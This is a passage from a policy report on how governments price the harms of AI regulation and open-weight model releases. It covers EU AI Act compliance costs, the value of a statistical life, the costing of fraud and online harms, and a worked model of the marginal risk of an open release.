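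CEPS had less reason to dispute a second figure. The Center had warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product if it needed a quality management system, meaning a set of documented procedures for keeping products up to standard. CEPS objected that it had estimated €193,000–330,000 to set up the system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. But the study adds these amounts together and gives a first-year total of €264,400–401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no existing system. The study's range for a company with 50 employees is €216,000–319,000, so the Center's figure was too high for a business of that size but about right for the larger one.

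The Commission had left out these set-up costs. Its staff said that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems, and that counting the costs would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's defense of its figures, if true, undermined the need for the law. A spokesperson answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies.

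Both sides had a point. If companies already do a third of what a law requires, the law adds only the other two-thirds of the cost, but it also adds less protection. A law can still be worthwhile if it makes careless companies do what careful ones already do. An analyst would then count both the careless companies' costs and the harm they would otherwise have caused. The Commission subtracted existing good practice from the costs but couldn't do the same for the benefits, because it had no estimate of them.

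The Center for Data Innovation also left some costs out of its total. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a summary of the center's report, describes lost investment in startups, slower digitization and the emigration of entrepreneurs as "additional unquantifiable costs."

### The rules for open-weight models came later

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and include most of the well-known open-weight models. None of the detailed choices that the assessment lists under each option concerns general-purpose models or the publication of weights. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the law in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Parliament added its own in June 2023, and the two sides agreed on the final rules in December 2023.

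Parliament and the member states assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate and necessary, under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions. Neither appears to have published an impact assessment of the rules on general-purpose models or of the exemptions for open-source ones.

The resulting law treats open-weight models differently depending on whether they pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level.

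| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
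| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must release the model under a license that lets others use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A model whose license forbids commercial use does not qualify, even if anyone can download the weights. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

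The Act does not forbid developers to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk, but they must assess and reduce the risk. Legislators noted in the Act's preamble that compliance may be harder to ensure once an open-source model is public. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. It exempts developers from its security commitments if their model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption rests on the same reasoning as NTIA's third condition for marginal risk, since protecting a model from thieves prevents little harm if they can get a better one for free.

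The 2021 estimates help little in judging these rules. They are for an average system that costs €170,000 to develop, while OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train. They also rely on a table of standard office hours, which does not cover the specialist work of testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The exemptions excuse most open-source developers from writing documentation, which saves them some money and may encourage them to publish more. Nobody has quantified whether these gains exceed any extra harm from misuse. That extra harm could be small, because criminals do not need good documentation to misuse a model, and developers of the most capable models still have the full set of duties. But legislators chose which models to exempt without an estimate of the harm from either exempt or non-exempt models.

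### The Digital Omnibus and the liability proposal

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The requirements for high-risk systems were then due to start applying in August 2026. The Commission wanted to postpone them until no later than December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the main duties of open-weight developers in place.

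The Commission published a staff working document with this proposal instead of a full impact assessment. In it, staff concentrated on what companies and authorities would save. But a delay would also allow whatever harm the requirements would have prevented in the meantime. On the Commission's 2021 figures, a one-year delay would save companies up to €500 million in compliance costs, but the 2021 assessment includes no monetary estimate of that harm to compare with the saving.

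The Commission went somewhat further in its assessment of the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, for example by letting courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused the damage. The Commission estimated that clearer liability rules would add about €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, and that harmonized rules would raise the production value of relevant cross-border trade by 5–7 percent.

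The Commission could therefore model the benefits of AI legislation when it chose to. But it modeled the benefits to trade and investment from greater legal certainty, and did not estimate the injuries that developers might prevent if they had to pay for them. Parliament's research service published a complementary assessment in 2024, so Parliament can also commission such work when it wants to change a proposal. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

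### Should rights have a price?

There is a serious case for leaving rights out of the cost-benefit calculation. Analysts usually price a harm by asking what people would pay to avoid it, and poorer people can pay less. An analyst who valued freedom from discrimination this way could conclude that discrimination matters less when its victims are poor. Pricing a right also implies that a large enough profit can justify violating it. The European Commission rejected that idea. It gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer does not have to prevent it from discriminating against women, and wrote that in such a case the right prevails over the lost economic activity.

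EU law can also resolve such conflicts without converting rights into euros. A court asks whether a measure that limits a right is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Under this approach, officials might restrict a model that people use to make sexual images of children on the grounds that children have a right to protection, whatever the images cost society in money.

Officials still have to decide how much protection to require, as the Commission did when it rejected option 4. On the Commission's maximum estimates, that option would have cost roughly €3.4 billion to €5.8 billion more than option 3 in 2025. It would also have protected people better. Staff called it not cost-effective, implying that the extra protection was worth less than the extra cost. They may have been right, since most of the additional systems it would have covered posed little risk. But readers cannot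 check that judgment, because staff never said what they thought the extra protection was worth or how many people it would help.

The argument from rights also applies to a smaller share of the harms from open-weight models than of those from the products the Commission had in mind in 2021. Discrimination and loss of privacy are hard to express in money, but many misuse harms are easier to price. A fraud victim loses a definite sum, and a hospital hit by a cyberattack has to pay to restore its systems. Pricing the harm from abuse images may seem offensive, but officials can still estimate the number of victims and report it beside the costs.

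## How do regulators put a money value on deaths?

Regulators have more practice at putting a money value on deaths than on any other misuse harm. US agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they base on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. To apply this figure to an open-weight model, an analyst would also need to estimate how many deaths a restriction would prevent, which is much harder.

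### Small risks and many people

Suppose a safety measure lowers each person's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the measure is worth $14.2 million ÷ 100,000, or $142, to each person. In a city of 100,000 people, it prevents one expected death, and the residents would together pay $14.2 million for it. In a country of 10 million, it prevents 100 expected deaths and is worth $1.42 billion.

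Each person in this example pays for a slightly lower risk of dying that year, and nobody knows who would have died. The EPA therefore stresses that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. A town might spend far more than $14.2 million to rescue one trapped miner, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for that sum.

The calculation assumes people's willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk. For example, someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk. This is reasonable only while the payments are small compared with income. To avoid a 1-in-10 risk, the same person would have to pay $1.42 million, which is more than most people have, so an analyst can't apply the VSL unchanged to the large risks of a catastrophe.

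In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by the victim's expected earnings. That method puts almost no value on the life of a retired person, and it leaves out what people's lives are worth to themselves and their families. Since then, economists have mostly tried to measure what people will give up for safety.

### Evidence from wages

Most of the evidence behind the US figures comes from the labor market. Employers generally have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. If a job pays $1,420 more per year than an otherwise identical job and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, its workers are accepting $14.2 million per expected death.

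Jobs usually differ in other ways too, so economists use statistical methods to separate the extra pay for danger from pay for skill, hours and other factors. Some studies follow people who change jobs, which avoids comparing cautious workers with bold ones. Workers can also misjudge the danger. If they think a job is half as risky as it is, they will accept less extra pay for doing it, and the estimate will understate how much they value safety.

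The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* explains how the department chose its money value for a death. The department found 15 wage studies that used a federal census of workplace deaths, and it averaged the estimates from nine of them. Those estimates ranged from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 prices, and the average was $9.1 million. The department excluded two studies, with estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, because it found them implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average by 39 percent, to about $12.7 million.

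Researchers may also be more likely to publish estimates that look plausible or statistically strong. Viscusi, an economist who wrote or co-wrote most of the nine studies, reports in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that this may have inflated the VSL by 70–80 percent in studies that used older data on workplace deaths. Viscusi considers the newer census less prone to the problem, but warns against taking only the "best estimate" from each study. The department generally chose the estimate that each study's author seemed to prefer.

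### Evidence from surveys

Economists can instead ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. In the EPA's example, 100,000 people say what they would pay to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000 over the next year. If the average answer is $100, the VSL is $10 million.

A survey can describe a risk exactly and cover risks that no ordinary job carries, such as infection with an engineered disease. But respondents do not have to pay, and the amounts they state often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay about $200 to avoid a risk twice as large. If they offer only $120, their answers imply a VSL of $10 million for the smaller risk and $6 million for the larger one.

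Viscusi finds "rampant" publication bias in surveys used to value deaths and would use them only for illnesses that differ greatly from workplace injuries. Many deaths from a biological attack would fit that exception. Wage studies are a closer match for deaths from a bombing or a sabotaged machine, although they measure workers' choices and an attack could kill anyone.

### Updating the figure

The Department of Transportation doesn't commission new studies every year. It adjusts its 2012 figure for prices and for real income, meaning income after inflation:

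**new VSL = old VSL × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new real income ÷ old real income)^e**

The exponent *e* is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1 percent. The department uses 1. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose 3.23 percent and real earnings rose 1.79 percent, so the VSL rose from $9.14 million to $9.6 million ($9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179). Applying the same method each year has brought the VSL to $14.2 million.

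Estimates of the elasticity for the United States range from about 0.25 to 1.6, and Viscusi thinks a value below 1 may have better support. The choice makes little difference over a few years. With an elasticity of 0.55, which the department used before 2013, the 2015 figure would have been $9.5 million. The difference would become much larger over several decades of rising incomes.

### The same deaths at different values

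Circular A-4 does not set a single value of a statistical life (VSL), so agencies choose their own. The 2003 text endorsed values between $1 million and $10 million in the prices of the time. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security adopt the Department of Transportation's figure, then $13.2 million. The EPA long used its own value, which was about $11.7 million when the agency stopped monetizing some deaths in January 2026.

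European governments usually use lower values. The UK's Department for Transport values each prevented road death at roughly £2 million. A 2019 European Commission handbook on the costs of transport puts a road death at about €3.3 million in 2016 prices. For international comparison, the OECD's *Mortality risk valuation in policy assessment* gives average starting values for analysts to adjust to the country and the type of policy.

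| Value | One death | 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, 2025 | $14.2 million | $1.42 billion |
| US Department of Homeland Security, 2023 | $13.2 million | $1.32 billion |
| EPA, until January 2026 | About $11.7 million | About $1.17 billion |
| OECD, high-income countries | $7.1–8.5 million | $710–850 million |
| European Commission, road deaths | About €3.3 million | About €330 million |
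| UK, road deaths | About £2 million | About £200 million |
| OECD, low- and middle-income countries | About $1 million | About $100 million |

The price years and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of value can still determine whether a policy passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a restriction on open-weight models would cost $1 billion and prevent 100 expected deaths, for example by cutting the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 10 percentage points. The restriction would pass at any of the three US values and fail at all the others.

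Even a single agency's value is uncertain. In 2016, the Department of Transportation told its analysts to use $9.6 million per death as the main figure, then repeat their calculations with $5.4 million and $13.4 million. Applying the same proportions to today's $14.2 million gives a range of about $8 million to $20 million, so 100 deaths would be valued at between $800 million and $2 billion.

The OECD calls income perhaps the most important determinant of the VSL, so the objection about poorer people's ability to pay applies to deaths too. Agencies largely avoid this problem within a country by using one value for everyone. Viscusi calculates that the average US value is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay, so the uniform figure gives them more protection than their own spending would. The objection still applies between countries. If a model published in California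 helped someone kill 100 people in a poor country, the OECD's values would put the loss at about $100 million.

### Counting years instead of deaths

A pandemic that mostly kills people over 80 takes fewer years of life than one that mostly kills people in their twenties, but the VSL is the same for each death. Some economists therefore value each year of life lost. They usually calculate this value by dividing the VSL by the number of years a typical person has left, after discounting the later years.

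Discounting at 3 percent reduces 40 remaining years of life to the equivalent of 23.1. Dividing $14.2 million by 23.1 gives about $614,000 a year. A new study by Viscusi, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), estimates $600,000 to $800,000 a year at the same rate.

The discount rate has a large effect on the value of each year. Without discounting, the $14.2 million spread evenly over 40 years comes to $355,000 a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, distant years count for much less, so each year has to be worth about $1.45 million to reach the same total.

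Counting life-years lost instead of deaths can considerably change the estimated loss from an attack. If a disease killed 100 people who each had five years left to live, the loss would be $1.42 billion at the ordinary VSL but about $281 million at $614,000 per discounted life-year. Viscusi recommends life-year values only for very short extensions of life. He and a co-author found that the value of a year changes with age, so multiplying one fixed amount by the years remaining is inaccurate.

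Agencies also have political reasons to be cautious about adjusting for age. In 2003, the EPA used a "senior discount" for people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and the public outcry has discouraged agencies from trying it again. The Department of Transportation tells its analysts not to adjust for age but to inform decision-makers if a rule particularly affects infants or the elderly.

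### Whether children count for more

In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a VSL of $26 million for people under 18, which was twice the adult value. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and returned to one value for all ages.

The Commission gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2026). The doubling rested on five articles about four surveys, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys covered deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and contaminated food, while the Commission deals with dangerous products. The value would have halved on a person's 18th birthday. The Commission also feared that courts would strike down rules that relied on the higher figure, and that the public would suspect it of inflating benefits.

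The thin evidence is the most convincing of these reasons. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research the Commission had relied on, also told it that the size of any difference between children and adults was uncertain. But the withdrawal doesn't rule out that people value children's safety more than their own. If misuse of a model mainly threatened children, an analyst could still report their deaths separately so that officials could openly give them extra weight.

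### Injuries

Most attacks injure more people than they kill. Economists have few direct estimates of what people would pay to avoid injuries of different severity, so the Department of Transportation values each injury as a fraction of the value of a statistical life. The fractions come from research that rated injuries by how much quality of life the victims lose and for how long.

| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
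|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

The analyst counts each victim once, at the level of their worst injury. Suppose a hypothetical attack on a chemical plant kills 10 people, seriously injures 40 and causes minor injuries to 200. The deaths come to $142 million, the serious injuries to $59.6 million and the minor ones to $8.5 million, for a total of about $210 million. Counting only deaths would leave out almost a third of the loss.

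The department designed the scale for accidents, not for infections or the psychological damage of an attack. It may fit the victims of an explosion fairly well.

### Whether deaths from attacks deserve a premium

Many people dread dying in a terrorist attack or an epidemic more than dying in a car crash. If they would pay more to avoid such a death, the ordinary VSL is too low for analyses of misuse. The Department of Transportation's guidance applies one value whatever the nature of the risk, which rules out a premium. Houser and Sunstein did not add one either, even though Homeland Security is the department most concerned with terrorism.

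The closest evidence in Viscusi's review is about cancer. In one survey, people valued preventing a death from bladder cancer 20 percent more than preventing an ordinary death, and an earlier survey found a larger premium for blood cancer. A 20 percent premium would raise the value of preventing 100 deaths from $1.42 billion to $1.70 billion. Cancer usually involves a long illness before death, and the premium may reflect a wish to avoid that illness. It might therefore also apply to deaths from an engineered disease that kills after weeks in the hospital, but there is less reason to apply it to deaths from a bomb.

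Dread is also hard to distinguish from a mistake about probability. Suppose people will pay $284 for a measure that reduces their risk of dying in an attack by 1 in 100,000. That appears to imply a VSL of $28.4 million, twice the usual figure. But if they wrongly believe the measure reduces the risk by 2 in 100,000, they are valuing each expected death at the usual $14.2 million. An analyst who applied the doubled figure to the true risk reduction would build that mistake into policy.

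A premium would also mean that a government saves fewer people with the same budget. If it doubled the value of preventing a death from an attack, it could spend $28 million to prevent one death from terrorism while refusing to spend $15 million to prevent one on the roads. Supporters of a premium can reply that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is supposed to reflect what people want, and that people may reasonably want more protection from deliberate killing.

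People also dread effects of an attack other than deaths. Survivors may stop using trains or avoid hospitals, for example, and these losses belong under their own heading in the analysis. If an analyst adds them and also raises the VSL for dread, the total may count the same fear twice. It is more transparent to use the ordinary VSL in the main estimate and show separately how a dread premium would change the result. Doubling the VSL can at most double the benefit from prevented deaths, so the premium would change the conclusion only when costs and benefits are fairly close.

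### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The EPA has gone furthest in abandoning the practice of putting a money value on deaths. In its gas turbine analysis, EPA (2026) said it would count only tons of emissions for fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its models to monetize the health effects. It estimated that the turbine rule would save industry a net $33.8 million to $87.0 million through 2032, at a 3 percent discount rate.

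The EPA listed the valuation of deaths among its uncertainties, but most of its objections were about earlier steps, such as how emissions spread and whether low levels of pollution still kill. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) replies that the agency had reported such uncertainties for decades, using ranges and alternative assumptions. It also points out that the agency continued to give dollar figures for costs, which are uncertain too.

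Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* gives an example of what such an omission can hide. The EPA's central estimates for its 2024 standard on fine particles were about $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits in 2032. The benefits would still exceed the costs if they were overstated by a factor of 30.

An EPA spokeswoman would not say whether the agency would also stop using the VSL outside its clean-air rules. Not all agencies have followed the EPA. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million figure took effect on March 20, 2026, and HHS (2026), the health department, published updated values the same month. The Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped only its higher value for children. An agency that proposed a rule on open-weight models could therefore still put a money value on the deaths it expected to prevent, using a figure that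 other agencies already accept.

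## How are fraud, cyberattacks and sexual abuse images priced?

Most of the AI misuse seen so far has killed nobody. Fraud victims lose their savings, companies lose days of production, and people find fake sexual images of themselves online. Governments have methods for pricing such harm, and the UK has applied them to online crime in unusual detail. *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment of a law that requires websites to protect their users, puts money values on seven kinds of online harm.

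### What goes into the price of a crime

Analysts usually add up four costs: the money or property the victim loses, the cost of the response, the work the victim can't do, and the physical and emotional injury. For stalking, UK officials used the following costs per victim, in 2016/17 prices.

| Cost | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | £21,920 | 74% |
| Lost output | £6,560 | 22% |
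| Health services | £1,210 | 4% |
| **Total** | **£29,690** | **100%** |

An analyst who counted only medical bills and lost work would miss about three-quarters of this loss.

To put a value on emotional harm, officials multiply the chance that a victim becomes ill, the fraction of quality of life the illness takes away, how long it lasts, and the value of a year in full health. In the case of cyberbullying, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology assumed that 37 percent of victims become depressed, that depression reduces quality of life by 14.5 percent for two months (0.167 years), and that a healthy year is worth £71,385:

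**0.37 × 0.145 × 0.167 × £71,385 ≈ £640 per victim**

With about 912,000 victims aged 10 to 15, that comes to roughly £580 million a year.

The inputs to this calculation are weak. The 37 percent comes from an anti-bullying charity's survey, and some of those children might have become depressed anyway. The 14.5 percent is a figure for depression after non-violent crime in general. Countries also value a healthy year very differently. At the $614,000 per life-year derived earlier from the US value of a statistical life, two months of the same depression would cost about $14,900, compared with £1,728 in the UK calculation.

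### Stolen money and real losses

If a criminal tricks someone out of $3,000, the victim is $3,000 poorer and the criminal is $3,000 richer. Economists call this a transfer, because the money has changed hands but still exists. Circular A-4 tells US agencies to keep transfers out of their cost and benefit totals and discuss them separately.

Fraud also uses up time and resources, which is a loss to society as a whole. Suppose the criminal spends $200 worth of time and software on the fraud, the bank spends $150 investigating it, and the victim's lost time and distress are valued at $500. If the analyst treats the stolen $3,000 purely as a transfer, the fraud costs society $850.

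Many people would object that a government has no reason to count a thief's gain as a benefit. If the analyst ignores the criminal's gains and expenses, the cost is $3,650: the stolen $3,000, the bank's $150 and the victim's $500. The cost is the same if the criminal lives abroad and the analyst counts only effects on the country's own residents, as US agencies mainly do, because the money has left the country. Treating stolen money purely as a transfer could therefore greatly understate the national loss from international fraud.

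A company's estimate of its losses from a cyberattack can also be accurate but too high for a cost-benefit analysis, which counts losses to the whole country. If a factory pays a $1 million ransom, spends $2 million restoring its computers and loses $4 million of production, the company is $7 million worse off. But if its competitors make up $3 million of the lost production at no extra cost, the country loses only $3 million if the ransom stays in the country, or $4 million if it goes abroad.

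UK officials valued fraud at an average of £1,611 per incident. They warned that this figure relied on data from 2015/16 and that they had applied it to every type of fraud, from a fake concert ticket to a romance scam that takes someone's life savings. An analyst who uses the figure for AI-assisted fraud should check how much of the £1,611 is stolen money and whether the frauds that AI makes easier are typical.

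### The UK's £254 billion

The officials multiplied the cost of each harm by an estimate of how often it occurs, or used a share of a national total where they had no cost per incident. Their results for ten years, in 2019 prices, were:

| Online harm | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Cyberstalking | £218 billion |
| Fraud | £18.9 billion |
| Child sexual abuse involving physical contact | £7.6 billion |
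| Cyberbullying | £5.9 billion |
| Illegal drug sales | £3.9 billion |
| Modern slavery | £0.3 billion |
| Hate crime | £0.1 billion |
| **Total** | **About £254 billion** |

Cyberstalking makes up 86 percent of the total. Officials took the number of victims, 807,000 a year, from a crime survey that asked people whether someone had repeatedly sent them obscene or threatening messages or posted such material about them. They valued the harm to each victim at the full cost of a stalking case, because a stalking charity had found that online stalking does as much psychological damage as stalking in person. Some of these victims probably suffered much less harm than this figure reflects.

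Officials calculated that the act would cover its costs if it prevented 1.3 percent of the harm they had priced. If cyberstalking is left out of that total, the act would have to prevent about 9 percent of the remaining harm.

The required reduction was higher in earlier versions. The UK government's *The Online Safety Bill*, which covered a draft of the law and did not count fraud, put it at 3.1 percent. According to the UK government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), it was 2.1 percent in the 2022 version. The figure fell because the harm that officials counted rose about fourfold between the first and last assessments, from roughly £6.5 billion a year to £26.5 billion, while the yearly benefit needed to cover the law's costs rose less, from about £201 million to £345 million. Most of the increase in harm must have come from cyberstalking, which now costs more than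 all the harms in the first version combined. Officials had previously estimated cyberstalking from the share of stalking offenses that the police marked as online.

The £254 billion is the cost of harm that would occur without the law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it could not precisely estimate how much of that harm the law would prevent, and it left the benefits out of its main calculation of net value. The police data had a related weakness, because officers mark an offense as online if any part of it took place online, even if the offender would have committed it anyway. Analysts face the same problem when they estimate how much crime open-weight models add.

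### Sexual abuse images

Governments have had the most trouble pricing sexual abuse images, the harm for which NTIA found the clearest evidence of marginal risk. The UK estimates that child sexual abuse involving physical contact costs an average of £89,200 per victim. About 19 percent of recorded contact offenses had an online element, so officials attributed about £1 billion a year to online activity. They could not separate out the harm from images alone, so their total excludes children who appear in fake images but have not been physically abused.

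The UK has also assessed a law aimed directly at AI models that people adapt to produce such images. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Economic Note 1008* (2025) estimates that a new offense covering these models would cost the government about £30,000 over ten years. Officials did not put a money value on the benefits, citing a lack of data, but they expected those of this and three related measures to be significant.

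The cost is so low partly because officials assumed there would be hardly any offenders. On web pages analyzed by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, 0.02 percent of such material was made with AI. Officials assumed that the same share of image offenders use an AI model. The courts deal with an average of 2,802 people a year for making or distributing indecent images of children, and 0.02 percent of that is about half a person. Officials also assumed that cases would grow by 36 percent a year for five years, to between two and three people a year. They based this growth rate on a rise in AI discussions on a single dark web forum over about six months. They also assumed that these offenders would already face charges for the images, so the new offense would change only the length of their sentences.

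*Economic Note 1008* also covers a new offense of exploiting children for crime, such as drug dealing. Officials had no estimate of the benefits for this offense either, but they borrowed a cost of about £422,000 per case from research on forced labor and calculated that the offense's benefits would cover its cost if it prevented 48 cases in ten years. They did no such calculation for the AI offense, where preventing a single case of contact abuse would be worth almost three times the offense's cost. They were right, however, that £89,200 is not a suitable price for image abuse, because victims can suffer again each time someone shares the images.

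It is now a crime in the UK to adapt, possess or supply an image generator for child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The law targets specially adapted models, as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended. Many of the image models that offenders use are below the 10-billion-parameter limit in NTIA's report, so an analysis restricted to larger models would leave out much of this harm.

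The EU's 2022 proposal against child sexual abuse would have required online services to detect, report and remove abuse material. In the executive summary of its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that this would cost service providers €1.6 billion at the start and €1.5 billion a year, and public authorities another €825.6 million a year. The summary gave no figures for the savings, which it listed as lower health spending, fewer employment problems and less lost productivity. The Commission's staff tried to quantify the benefits in the full assessment, but warned that their figures gave only an order of magnitude because nobody knew how much abuse took place on services that reported little of it.

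Better research would make online child sexual exploitation easier to price. ICMEC Australia's *Costs of OCSEA in Australia* (2024), based on a six-month review, concluded that far less is known about the costs of this abuse than about its victims and offenders.

Analysts could still price parts of the harm. UK officials put the police cost of a simple case involving indecent images at £2,700 to £6,800, so 1,000 extra cases would cost the police £2.7 million to £6.8 million, excluding any trials. Analysts could also use the formula for emotional harm. If half the victims of fake images became depressed for six months, with the same 14.5 percent loss of quality of life, the harm would be about £2,600 per victim. If the images kept resurfacing and the depression lasted five years, it would be about £26,000. These durations are hypothetical, but the difference means an analyst would need to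 know how long the images circulate as well as how many people appear in them.

### How reliable are totals for cybercrime?

Estimates of total losses from cybercrime vary widely. The European Commission's *Impact assessment on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* (2022), which supported a law on the security of hardware and software, put the worldwide cost at €5.5 trillion a year by 2021, or about 7 percent of the world's economic output. According to EUbusiness' *EU cybersecurity rules ensure more secure hardware and software*, the Commission also used much smaller figures from an earlier assessment when it presented the law. These were at least €10 billion a year for data breaches and at least €65 billion a year for attempts to disrupt internet traffic. They are minimums for only two kinds of attack, so they don't contradict the larger figure, but they are too far below it to confirm it.

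The Commission estimated that this law could save companies in the EU €180–290 billion a year in costs from cyber incidents by making products more secure. That is a lot to expect from a law on product security. If the EU's share of the €5.5 trillion matched its share of world output, its losses would be about €1 trillion a year, and the law would have to prevent about 18 to 29 percent of them. Still, the Commission was willing to put a price on deliberate attacks in 2022, a year after it described the safety benefits of the AI Act as "not quantifiable".

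National figures are more solid, but they also vary. The UK assessment gives two counts of fraud in England and Wales for the year ending March 2022, 4.5 million and 3.5 million. At £1,611 per fraud, the difference is worth £1.6 billion a year. Victims reported only about 13 percent of frauds to the national reporting center, so a total based on reports would miss most of them. Reported losses can also rise because more victims come forward, even if criminals haven't stolen more.

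### From a national total to open-weight models

Even a perfectly accurate total for fraud would overstate the harm from releasing a model, because it would include frauds committed without AI, frauds committed with closed models, and frauds that criminals would have committed some other way. The table below starts with the UK's lower count, 3.5 million frauds at £1,611 each, and removes these three groups in turn. Only the first row uses official figures, and the percentages are hypothetical.

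| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of all fraud in England and Wales | £5.6 billion | £5.6 billion | £5.6 billion |
| Share in which criminals used AI to produce text, voices or images | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those that involved an open-weight model released that year | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of those that criminals could not have committed with other tools | 2% | 10% | 30% |
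| **Yearly harm added by the new models** | **£0.6 million** | **£28 million** | **£338 million** |

In the middle case, the open-weight models released that year together add harm equal to 0.5 percent of the national total.

The high estimate is 600 times the low one, and almost none of that uncertainty comes from the national total. Using the higher count of 4.5 million frauds would raise each result by only 29 percent, and treating half of the £1,611 as a transfer would halve it. Changing the last percentage from 2 to 30 multiplies the result by 15.

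The fraud count also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it indicates only the scale of the problem. A government doing this analysis today would need a current count and a survey of recent cases showing how often criminals used AI and which models they chose. It would still have to estimate the last percentage some other way.

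## How can the probability of harm from an open release be estimated?

An analyst who has put a price on a misuse harm still needs to know how likely it is. An attack that has never happened has no past frequency to work from, so analysts break it into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply the estimates.

### The chain from a model to a harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for estimating the expected yearly damage from a type of attack. The method multiplies the number of people who attempt the attack, the number of attempts each person makes in a year, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage each success does. Comparing the results for attackers with and without AI shows the effect of the model's uplift, which is the increase it gives in people's ability to cause harm.

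Regulators of other dangerous technologies use similar calculations. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

A government considering an open release needs to estimate the marginal risk, so it compares attackers who use the new model with the same attackers using the best alternative. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise recommends setting limits on misuse by expected harm, separating the harm that AI adds from the harm that would occur without it, and taking account of how developers release a model. For deaths, the calculation is:

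**extra expected deaths a year = people who would try × share who would use the model × (chance of success with it − chance with the best alternative) × deaths per success**

The inputs below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Link | Illustrative input |
|---|---|
| People who would try in a year | 20 |
| Share who would use the new model | 50% |
| Chance of success with the new model | 0.3% |
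| Chance of success with the best alternative | 0.1% |
| Average deaths per successful attack | 5,000 |
| **Extra expected deaths a year** | **20 × 0.5 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 5,000 = 100** |

The ten people who use the model would cause 150 expected deaths a year, but 50 of those would happen even without it. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, the other 100 are valued at $1.42 billion a year. In most years, though, nobody would die. With these inputs, the model would add an average of one successful attack every 50 years, which would kill 5,000 people.

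The formula also assumes that the release doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. If the release encouraged ten more people to attempt one with the model, they would add 150 expected deaths (10 × 0.003 × 5,000). The analyst would count all 150, because these people would otherwise have done nothing. In this example, attracting new attackers does more harm than helping existing ones.

### How errors carry through

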